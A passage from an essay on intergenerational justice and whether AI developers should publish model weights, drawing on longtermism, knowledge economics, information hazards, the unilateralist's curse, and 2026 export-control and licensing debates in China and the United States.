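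Irreversibility matters to longtermists because a lasting state affects so many people. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green until it falls into a hole and stays there. Human extinction would be one such hole. A world under the influence of badly designed AI systems might be another, because these systems could outlast any particular computer if people copied their code.

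But if two decisions have equally good expected outcomes, a longtermist has no further reason to prefer the reversible one, and so would consider the hosted and published models equally bad. If publishing did harm of 99 instead of 100, the longtermist would publish, while someone who accepts the power argument might still host. The power argument does not determine how much extra harm they should accept to leave later people in control.

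The two approaches also treat small probabilities differently. By the longtermists' arithmetic, a release that raised the chance of a nearly worthless future by 0.001 percentage points would mean a billion fewer lives in expectation, while one that lowered it by as much, perhaps by helping safety researchers, would save a billion. Nobody can estimate the effect of a single release that precisely, so the calculation may not show whether to publish. A theory of justice can instead limit the risk itself. *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (Doorn, 2025) suggests that some projects may need a ceiling on the risk they impose on future generations, much as safety standards protect people today. A ceiling could rule out a dangerous release even if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms. Applying it would still require an estimate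 of the risk, though a rougher one may be enough.

In practice, longtermists and defenders of justice between generations can agree about many releases. Neither group objects to a harmless permanent release, and neither gives a death in 2200 less weight merely because it comes later. Both have strong reasons to oppose publishing a model that would seriously raise the chance of a lasting catastrophe, unless withholding it would raise that chance even more. If hosting would bring nearly all the benefits of publication without giving the host lasting power, both should prefer hosting. Longtermists would prefer it because later people could correct a mistake, and defenders of justice between generations could add that the decision would then belong to the people who have to live with it.

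## Published knowledge as an inheritance

Later generations inherit both the benefits and the dangers of what earlier people published. In November 1859 the Prussian academy of sciences printed a nine-page paper by Bernhard Riemann about how many prime numbers there are below a given size. Mathematicians still use the paper, though Prussia no longer exists. Riemann also wrote in a private note that some of the paper's unproved statements came from an expression he had not simplified enough to publish. About thirty years passed before Jacques Hadamard could prove all but one of those statements, and he still had no idea what the expression was.

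### Sharing without loss

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Riemann's paper is non-rival, so any number of heirs can each have all of it, whereas ten heirs who divide a farm equally get a tenth each.

Kenneth Arrow, who later wrote with Fisher about irreversible development, argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that private companies would do too little research. Passing information on costs almost nothing, so any price on it excludes people who could have used it at no loss to anyone. But inventors who cannot charge have less reason to invent. Arrow concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies should pay for some research. An AI company that gives its weights away faces the same problem, since its competitors can use for free a model it spent heavily to train.

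Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, put non-rivalry at the centre of a theory of economic growth. In Romer's model, the new knowledge that researchers produce in a year is

ΔA = δ × H × A,

where A is the stock of existing knowledge, H is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is its productivity. With twice as much knowledge to draw on, the same researchers discover twice as much. A company with a patent can stop its rivals from manufacturing its design but not from learning from it, so even private inventions help later researchers. A well-kept secret does not. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had grown enormously without speeding up growth, perhaps because discoveries become harder once people have made the easy ones. Published knowledge may still make later research more productive, but by less than Romer assumed.

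### A duty to pass it on

Scientists treated discoveries as common property long before economists explained why this might be efficient. In a 1942 essay now known as *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton listed this practice among four norms of science and called it "communism", in the non-political sense of common ownership. Under this norm, a discovery belongs to the community because it grows out of many people's work, and the discoverer gets recognition but no right to control its use. Henry Cavendish left important findings unpublished in the eighteenth century, and Merton thought his modesty was misplaced.

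The norm partly solves Arrow's problem, because scientists who want credit have to publish. It offers less guidance on what they should do with a dangerous finding. By the time Merton's essay appeared, American physicists had agreed to keep their work on nuclear fission out of the journals.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that justice requires each generation to save a fair amount for the next. These "just savings" include knowledge, culture, techniques and skills as well as factories and machines, much as Brown Weiss's trust includes cultural resources. Their purpose is to support just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, a generation has to preserve them but need not keep making its successors richer. The principle therefore gives a stronger reason to publish the knowledge that courts, schools and hospitals depend on than to release a slightly better chatbot.

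UNESCO has adopted non-binding texts that support both sharing knowledge and exercising caution. Under the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997), people should pass on humanity's cultural heritage and may use the common heritage of humankind only if they do not compromise it irreversibly. The *Recommendation on Open Science* (2021) recommends making access to scientific knowledge as open as possible, with proportionate restrictions for reasons such as national security and human rights. Neither text settles what to do when publication itself is irreversible.

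### A proof that anyone can check

The statement that Hadamard could not prove became known as the Riemann hypothesis. It implies that the number of primes up to x stays close to a known estimate, with an error that grows barely faster than the square root of x. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was even less ready for readers than Riemann's expression had been. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it anyway, but only as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

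Volunteers needed a day to establish that the proof was correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they first checked that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Mathlib, a free library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained that statement. It came from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and it was written before any proof existed. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved matched the statement in Mathlib. Finally, several independent checkers went through the proof itself, using an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original. The people who built Lean and Mathlib had given all this away, and without it nobody could have trusted such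 a huge proof file.

Others began analysing the proof the day it came out. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps fourteen components and links them to the code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published the scripts for a separate check at the University of Waterloo so that anyone could repeat it. Rubinstein also used three companies' AI tools to write a guide in the style of classical number theory, which grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The longer draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Readers will also need to check that such guides match the code. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one.

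Outsiders had less success in shortening the proof. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* ("Riemann proof code slashed by 99.5 per cent"), reports that only one of the original files contained comments. Deleting the code that the final theorems did not use removed at most about 8 per cent of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. It passed Rubinstein's checks on 26 November.

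The most useful improvement came from the company that had produced the proof. Five days is too short to show that outsiders could not have done as well, but people with better tools can presumably get more out of the same published knowledge. Outsiders also gained more than the theorem. Jay writes that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original proof, and that the rest builds the mathematics it needs, including established theories that nobody had put into Mathlib before. Mathematicians may be able to reuse these parts for problems unrelated to primes.

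Few people understand the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis yet. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it the least "digested" of three new results. But mathematicians can already use it. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that they had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all of these now hold without the "if".

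Publication helps people find mistakes, too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres records that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours.

### A gift that nobody can decline

Yates compares the practical importance of the Riemann hypothesis to that of understanding the atom before nuclear power existed. Useful applications may follow, but understanding the atom also led to the bomb.

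Someone who inherits a house with more debt than value can usually refuse it. Published knowledge is harder to refuse, because people who choose not to use it still have to live among those who do. Knowledge is also non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and this benefits criminals too. Even if a thousand hospitals use a published method for finding weaknesses in software, an attacker can use it just as easily and pays no more for it.

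In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either harms people or enables someone to harm them. Some of these risks come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A general idea can be dangerous without any details if people learn from it what is worth attempting. Even drawing attention to something already public may help an attacker who would have overlooked it.

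Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

Language models have changed these risks since 2011. A virus's genetic sequence was of little use to someone without training in biology, but a sufficiently capable model could explain what to do with it. Keeping quiet about an obscure paper also protects people less if a model can find it for anyone who asks the right question.

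In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that more openness would probably do mostly good in the short term, by spreading useful technology faster. In the longer term, openness about source code and research could make competition so close that no developer could slow down for safety without falling behind. Openness about safety methods and developers' goals seemed good in both periods. Bostrom noted that the value of openness may depend on whose interests count. People alive now have reason to want fast progress, because they may die before the benefits arrive. Future generations would lose much less from a delay and far more from a catastrophe.

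When Bostrom wrote this, leading companies published much of their research, and nobody could download a general-purpose model and use it the same day. Now the leaders keep many of their methods secret, but within a few months other companies publish the weights of models that are nearly as capable. The close competition that Bostrom feared now exists, although openness is not its only cause. For example, GPT-5.5 soon caught up with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, and GPT-5.5 is also closed.

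### Insight, method and finished tool

An insight is knowledge of how something is, a method is a way to do something, and a finished tool does it for people. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis is an insight. Alpöge's way of proving it is a method that other mathematicians may adapt, and the AI model that helped find the proof is a tool. Anthropic published the theorem and the proof but kept the model private. Moonshot published some of its methods and also a finished tool, K3.

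The closer a publication is to a finished tool, the less work it leaves for someone who wants to misuse it. In 1939 physicists learned that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more neutrons, which could split further nuclei. Turning this discovery into a bomb took six years and a vast industrial project. Knowing the method saves some of this work, though it saved the British bomb team little. With a finished tool, even people without skill or patience can start at once.

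Later generations also get a different share of the benefits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a published tool is worth 100 in its first decade and half as much in each following decade, as better tools replace it, while defending against its misuse costs 30 per decade for as long as copies exist. From the third decade on, people gain 25 or less and still pay 30, and by the end of the seventh the total cost exceeds the total benefit. The cost of defence may fall, however, or may no longer be due to the old tool once everyone has newer ones that are equally dangerous. In Gardiner's terms, the tool is a front-loaded good. An insight that others build on can be back-loaded, with little benefit at first and more in each generation, as Riemann's paper was.

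The case for publication is therefore usually strongest for insights, weaker for methods and weakest for tools, but the danger of the particular item matters more than its category. There is hardly any reason to withhold a finished tool such as a model that only translates between two small languages. But the insight that a certain small change would let a deadly virus spread between people might be extremely dangerous, because many laboratories could act on it, and insights are also harder to take back than methods or tools.

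### Whether weights are knowledge

People who know something can usually give reasons for it, but nobody can read from K3's 2.8 trillion numbers what the model has learned or why its answers should be right. Alpöge's 17-million-line proof was nearly as unreadable, yet strangers could confirm within a day that every step followed, and Sernau's team could rewrite the whole proof and show that it still established the same theorems. People can test a model's answers, but they have no comparable check for its weights, and without the training data and code they can't trace where the answers came from. Merton's norm is therefore a poor fit for weights on their own, since Merton had in mind findings that other scientists could scrutinise.

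Model weights are more like an improved variety of wheat, which farmers can grow and cross with other varieties without knowing how the breeder produced it. Weights also contain something like skill, which Rawls counts among the things worth passing on, so they can be part of a fair inheritance whether or not we call them knowledge. But the inheritance is incomplete without the data and code needed to rebuild the model. Publishing those as well would give later generations more understanding, though it would also make it easier for someone to build a more dangerous model.

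### Commons and rights of access

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proposes that the communities that produce and depend on data, models and computing power should govern them together. The proposal builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, some for centuries. Knowledge does not wear out like an overgrazed pasture, but people have limited time to store, document and check it, as the maintainers who received Anthropic's flaw reports discovered.

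Ostrom identified eight features that long-lasting commons tend to share, including clear boundaries around the resource and its users, a say for those users in the rules, monitoring, and penalties that fit the offence. Garrido-Merchán stresses that a resource open to all comers is not a governed commons. By this standard, published weights are not a governed commons, because no community controls who uses them. A community can govern the training data, shared computers and model testing, but to govern the use of the weights it would have to keep them only on machines it controlled.

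Crowcroft and colleagues argue for a right of access to AI across generations because the public contributed to the training data. They compare AI with older forms of knowledge. Patents and copyrights expire, which returns inventions and books to the public, and libraries lend books to people who can't afford them. They argue that restricting AI to paying customers would privatise the benefits of knowledge that the public created. They note that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI calls for "equitable access", but find no guarantee of access in the EU's AI Act or in American law.

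The public does not gain a right to a product just because it supplied the material. A novelist who learned to write by reading in a public library may still sell novels. But the copyright in those novels will expire, whereas a company can keep its model's weights secret indefinitely and never has to return anything to the public. Crowcroft and colleagues' argument is stronger on this point, though it supports a time limit on secrecy better than immediate free access.

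The right they propose covers what AI systems produce, so people could enjoy it through a hosted service without anyone publishing weights. Such a service lasts only as long as somebody pays to run it, and no company can guarantee that it will still exist in fifty years. For people not yet born to have this right, a longer-lived public body would have to provide access, as libraries do for books.

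## Who may decide for everyone who comes later

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison on 6 September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property without running it down. Jefferson inferred that no generation may bind the next with its debts or its laws. He calculated from a French table of death rates that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and eight months, so he thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years.

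Jefferson expected the objection that later generations could repeal any law they disliked. He wrote that the power of repeal was "not an equivalent" to having laws expire automatically, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could keep a law in force against the wishes of the majority. Madison answered in February 1790 that the living owe something for the improvements they inherit, and that one generation may run up a debt mainly for the benefit of the next.

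Thomas Paine took up the same question in *Rights of Man* (1791), an attack on Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). Burke had relied on the English Parliament of 1689, which submitted itself and its posterity to the new monarchs "for ever". Paine called the wish to govern from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He accepted old laws only because people who could repeal them have not done so, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". Burke thought of the living as tenants for life, who must not leave a ruin to those who come after them.

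Nobody can repeal a published model as they could a law, so inaction by later generations is not evidence of consent, and they may dislike the model intensely. Jefferson's remedy, an expiry date, also fails because a developer cannot make every copy stop working on a set date.

The Parliament of 1689 demanded obedience from people not yet born, but publishing a model doesn't require anyone to obey it. People in 2100 may ignore Kimi K3, and its release takes from them only the ability to make a rule against it that works on everyone. Publishing a model is therefore more like altering an inherited house than passing a law. Burke would forbid the tenants to ruin the house, and Madison would let them improve it. Somebody has to judge whether a particular release would be a ruin or an improvement, and so far developers have mostly judged for themselves.

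### One mistake among ten developers

Suppose ten developers hold similar models and all want to do what is best for everyone. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a team accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think it too risky to publish, but one member mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

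Giving every developer a veto produces the opposite problem. If publication needs all ten to agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good release harmful, they will block a good release 65 per cent of the time.

But developers' errors are rarely independent, because they run the same public tests, read the same government evaluations and hire one another's staff. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that something misleads all ten at once, and that otherwise each errs independently with a probability of about 5.3 per cent. Each developer is still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

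| Developers who must agree | Harmful release goes ahead, independent errors | Good release blocked, independent errors | Harmful release goes ahead, partly shared errors | Good release blocked, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | under 0.1% | 45% | 5% |
| Any two | 26% | under 0.1% | 14% | 5% |
| Six | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% | 5% |
| All ten | under 0.1% | 65% | 5% | 45% |

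Shared errors give the ten developers fewer separate chances to go wrong, which makes the curse milder, but they also make voting much less useful. A majority vote almost never approves a harmful release if the errors are independent, but here it does so 5 per cent of the time. If all errors were shared, every rule would fail 10 per cent of the time, the same rate as a single developer.

Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, anyone acting for the common good should behave roughly as the group would. They do not think this always requires a vote, since people can also discuss the decision, defer to the majority, or treat the others' restraint as evidence. Suppose that good and harmful releases are equally common and that each developer judges them correctly 90 per cent of the time. A developer that judges its release good should then be 90 per cent confident that it is. If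 it learns that two other developers, working independently, judged the same release harmful, its confidence should fall to 10 per cent.

In practice, restraint is weaker evidence than this, because companies also hold models back for other reasons. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons, since the company also sells cloud services. Similarly, a company that publishes a model for profit may have failed to consider the common good rather than misjudged it.

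Irreversibility makes the curse worse than the opposite problem, in which a veto blocks a good release. If the ten developers reconsider every three months and their errors are independent each time, the chance that somebody publishes the harmful model within four rounds is over 98 per cent. Under the veto rule, a good release that fails in one round can succeed in the next, and it has an 82 per cent chance of getting through within four rounds. These figures exaggerate the difference, since people who misjudge a model once will often misjudge it three months later for the same reason. But only a mistaken refusal can be reversed, as long as somebody still has the model and wants to publish it.

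### Company, state, international body or guardian

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that we can't tell whom a decision will affect until we know what has been decided. To be safe, we would have to include everyone any possible outcome might affect, which on most questions is nearly everybody. Deciding whether to release a powerful model would mean including people in every country and people not yet born.

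People not yet born cannot vote, so a more practical test is whether anyone must listen to arguments made on their behalf. Decision-makers should also publish reasons that outsiders can dispute, and there should be a way to correct their errors. Nobody can undo the release of a harmful model file, whoever approved it, so for releases, correction has to mean allowing appeals beforehand and improving the rules for the next model.

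A company knows its own model best and can decide quickly, but it doesn't have to listen to anyone. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, on why the company began publishing weights. Z.ai's leaders had seen from the success of DeepSeek's R1 that an open model could bring fame and some income, and Li thought Americans would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company. At Alibaba, according to Chinese press reports, the technical staff wanted to publish weights in full, while managers gave more weight to income from hosted access. These are ordinary business considerations that don't take later generations into account.

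Some people inside the industry want others to share the decision. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development deliberately. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among them. The signatories asked for tools to control the pace of research, but not for a public authority over model weights.

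A state can bind every company in its territory, and voters or courts may correct it. But it has much stronger reasons to consider its own citizens than to consider foreigners. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for Chinese security, because few people have the computers to threaten it and the United States already has stronger models. Even if this is right about China, a hospital in Kenya may still be at risk.

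Foreigners may also depend on a state whose government they cannot vote out. Lawfare compares the spread of Chinese open-weight models with Ethiopia's reliance on Chinese telecommunications equipment. Ethiopia could no longer do without its network, and it regained some bargaining power only after years and with the help of a rival supplier, which was also Chinese. A country that has downloaded a model is in a better position because it can keep using that model, but it has no say over whether the next one will be open.

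An international body could hear from more of the people affected, but no such body has authority over the release of models. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which aims to spread access to AI among developing countries. Membership may not bring much influence. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that receive open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but both include only those two countries.

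If powerful states created an authority, they would probably insist on vetoes. If five members each had a veto and independently misjudged 10 per cent of good releases, together they would block 41 per cent of them. They might also take longer to decide than other developers need to catch up.

Some countries have appointed an official to speak for future people. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not replace the first holder when his term ended in 2006. Hungary set up a similar office in 2008 and merged it into a general ombudsman's office about four years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, under a law passed the year before. The Welsh commissioner can examine how public bodies take account of the long term and make recommendations. Those bodies must publish a response, but the commissioner can't overrule them.

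Guardians are the only candidates whose job is to consider people not yet born. But those people can neither instruct a guardian nor dismiss one who misrepresents them, and current politicians can abolish the office, as Israel's and Hungary's did. A guardian with a veto would in effect be one more official imposing a view on later generations. The Welsh arrangement seems better suited to AI models. A national regulator would decide whether a model may be released, and a guardian could demand information, argue for or against the release, and get a public answer from the regulator. People abroad would still need someone to speak for them. For the most dangerous capabilities, requiring a second government's agreement would also make it less likely that one regulator's mistake settles the matter for the world.

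### The same tests for withholding

A developer that withholds a model usually consults no more people than one that publishes it. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos, and programmers who maintained software elsewhere had no part in that choice. But Anthropic published its reasons and later widened access. By these tests, it did poorly on hearing those affected and fairly well on the other two.

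The American government's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a similar weakness. None of the customers who lost access had a voice in the decision. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than chips. Two days after the government acted, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats both as responses to the shutdown. The American government was still able to correct its decision and did so.

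Outsiders find it harder to criticise a decision to withhold a model than a decision to publish one, because they may not know the model exists. Anyone can test a published model and complain about it. If a company quietly keeps a model that could find flaws in hospital equipment, the hospitals can't ask the company why. A fair procedure would therefore require developers to tell a regulator about powerful models they don't intend to release, and require the regulator to consider who is going without them.

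Unlike published weights, a law against publishing can at least have an expiry date. Jefferson's warning about repeal applies because the few companies allowed to use a restricted capability would have money and a strong motive to keep the restriction. If the law lapses unless legislators renew it, those companies have to win a vote to keep it instead of just blocking a vote to repeal it. Jefferson's nineteen years would be far too long, given how quickly models become obsolete.

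### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Their *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48") lists 23 of them under AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries would exempt any technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers.

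Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that China's export restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion weights. K3 is larger, but it is exempt because Moonshot had already published it. A new model of that size would need a licence.

The licence would be close to a formality for open release. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson promised that companies open-sourcing AI technology would get licences automatically and could export it almost as soon as they applied. Foreigners could go on using restricted models through websites and apps without a licence, but a company would need one to install such a model on a customer's computers abroad.

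The ministries would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI technology that helps people find software flaws. The spokesperson did not explain how officials would treat a general-purpose model that is good at both.

Observers disagree about what the draft means for open models. In a summary on the web page for CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri saw a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke thought Beijing was making clear that it could stop the outflow of models, but was not doing so.

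The evidence so far favours Thorbecke. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of its even stronger K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the consultation. The draft is also milder than some earlier ideas. CNAS notes that officials had talked to leading companies that summer about barring public release of the most advanced models. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, that would require developers of frontier models to pass a security assessment before open release and would in principle bar them from publishing technology central to national security.

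Still, a company applying for an automatic licence has to tell the government what it is about to publish, and officials could presumably stop granting such licences for one kind of model. Webster suggests that Beijing can wait because American companies will probably encounter new dangers first. Waiting works only if the danger becomes apparent before a Chinese developer has published a comparable model.

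The ministries did moderately well on the three tests. They consulted research institutes, industry associations and large companies before drafting, explained themselves in public, and then took comments from anyone for a month, until 15 November. They also promised to remove outdated technologies from the list. Foreign users could comment, but no one represented them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters must already register certain transfers while the final rules are pending.

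### Licences and free speech in the United States

American officials have no comparable power over published weights. Even the 2025 export rule exempted them, and the government rescinded that rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to Cheung and Wang.

Congress has since moved towards giving officials such a power. In September 2026 senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) added that the draft would override state AI laws. In a letter two days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations urged the Senate to let states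 go further. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, partly because companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford think would formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both of these bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

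The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, so officials would also learn about capable models that a company did not plan to release. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and open models have recently matched closed ones in far less time.

In the example of the ten developers, requiring a licence would greatly reduce the risk of a harmful release. If a regulator also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful release, the chance that one goes ahead falls from 65 per cent to 6.5 per cent. However, the regulator also blocks a tenth of the good releases. The benefit is smaller if the regulator relies on the developers' own tests, because it will then share their errors.

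The constitutional objection is that requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops people from speaking instead of holding them to account afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech and that the government could not require a licence to post it online. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges.

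Whether weights count as speech is a harder question than whether source code does. Programmers write code partly for other people to read, but nobody can read weights. Researchers do use weights to study how models work and to share results, though. Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights count as speech.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court described what such protections might be. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof. These rules would help anyone who wants reasons for a decision and a chance to have it corrected. For model weights, however, they protect only against wrongful refusals, which a judge can later reverse. A judge can do nothing about a wrongful approval once people have downloaded the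 files. Congress could let a guardian or another affected party challenge an approval before it takes effect, though this would delay some good releases. Judges could read the most dangerous evidence in private, so that the regulator's published reasons did not become instructions for causing harm.

Even a well-run licensing system can restrict only the publishers it has power over. In March 1979 a US federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. That September a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. An American licensing system for AI would have the same weakness if a developer abroad were ready to publish an equivalent model.

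## Leaving the decision to better-informed successors

If nobody alive today has a good claim to settle a question for everyone who comes later, an appealing option is to defer it, which means leaving the decision to successors who still have the means to make it. A developer defers the decision whether to publish a model's weights if it keeps them and passes them to its next managers, along with the test results and the authority to publish. A developer that publishes or deletes the weights has not deferred the decision.

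The argument for deferral holds only if successors know more about the question than we do, judge it at least as well, and still have the choice. The losses from waiting must also be no greater than the value of what is learned in the meantime. The argument about power between generations has weaker conditions, since it favours leaving a decision to successors even if they know no more than we do.

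### What time will teach

Next year's regulators will learn some things from police reports and insurance claims without anyone planning it, but they will learn others only if somebody pays for experiments. They may even know less than their predecessors. When the US nuclear weapons agency needed to make the warhead material Fogbank again, it had lost some of the knowledge of how to do so.

An earlier pause in research gives some evidence of how much people learn by waiting. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms until somebody had assessed the hazards. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Over the next few years laboratories used the technique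 without the accidents that people had feared, and the US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules. The biologists seem to have learned little about the danger from the pause itself. It gave them time to agree on precautions, and they then learned from careful experiments.

### The long reflection

Some philosophers apply the argument for deferral to the largest decisions humanity could make. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make its own destruction very unlikely, and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. Ord calls this period the long reflection.

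In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Will MacAskill*, MacAskill described the long reflection as a society that takes no drastic step that might fix one set of values until people have had a chance to guide the choice through reason, empathy and debate. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a state from which society could steer towards a nearly ideal future without yet knowing what that would be. He suggests that in such a state catastrophe is very unlikely, people with many different moral views can flourish, and many futures remain possible.

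The case for leaving the decision to later people assumes that they will judge at least as well as we do. Patel asked whether a long reflection might be dangerous. If moral change is a random walk and present values happen to be unusually good, another thousand years of change would probably make them worse. MacAskill answered that moral change is not entirely random, because better arguments tend to move people towards what is right, although he thinks this effect is weak. A weak effect can still prevail over centuries if nothing stronger opposes it. But a developer deciding whether to withhold a model until next year has little reason to rely on it, because officials will have more evidence by then but will probably be no wiser.

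Researchers can study whether people judge better under some conditions than others. MacAskill mentions an experiment in which people put on ceremonial robes and acted as trustees of the future. They recommended different policies from the ones they favoured as themselves, so taking on a role can change people's judgement, but the experiment does not show that the role improves it. Better evidence would come from comparing decisions whose results are now known, where some of the people deciding had been given more time or had heard more of the arguments than others.

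Successors' values will also depend on what they inherit. MacAskill observes that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would regard the outcome as moral progress. In a much milder way, people who grow up asking one AI model for advice may approve of its release partly because the model has shaped their opinions. People who have only ever rented AI from three companies may find that arrangement equally natural. In either case, their approval would be weak evidence that we chose well. Successors will not be neutral judges, but deferring the decision can preserve several ways of living with AI for them to compare.

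The economist Robin Hanson objected in *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that many small choices add up, within decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something close to a world government. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill raised a related worry about a "lock-in paradox", in which a society may have to make some institutions permanent to keep any single set of values from becoming permanent. Institutions that protect free debate seem worth the risk of making them permanent, but a world government would be much harder to justify because a ruling group could use it to gain the lasting control that the long reflection is supposed to prevent.

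### Deciding when to stop waiting

*Better Futures* lists four ways of keeping options open: making explicitly temporary commitments, slowing the "intelligence explosion" (in which AI rapidly improves AI), preventing autocracy once AI is very advanced, and governing outer space.

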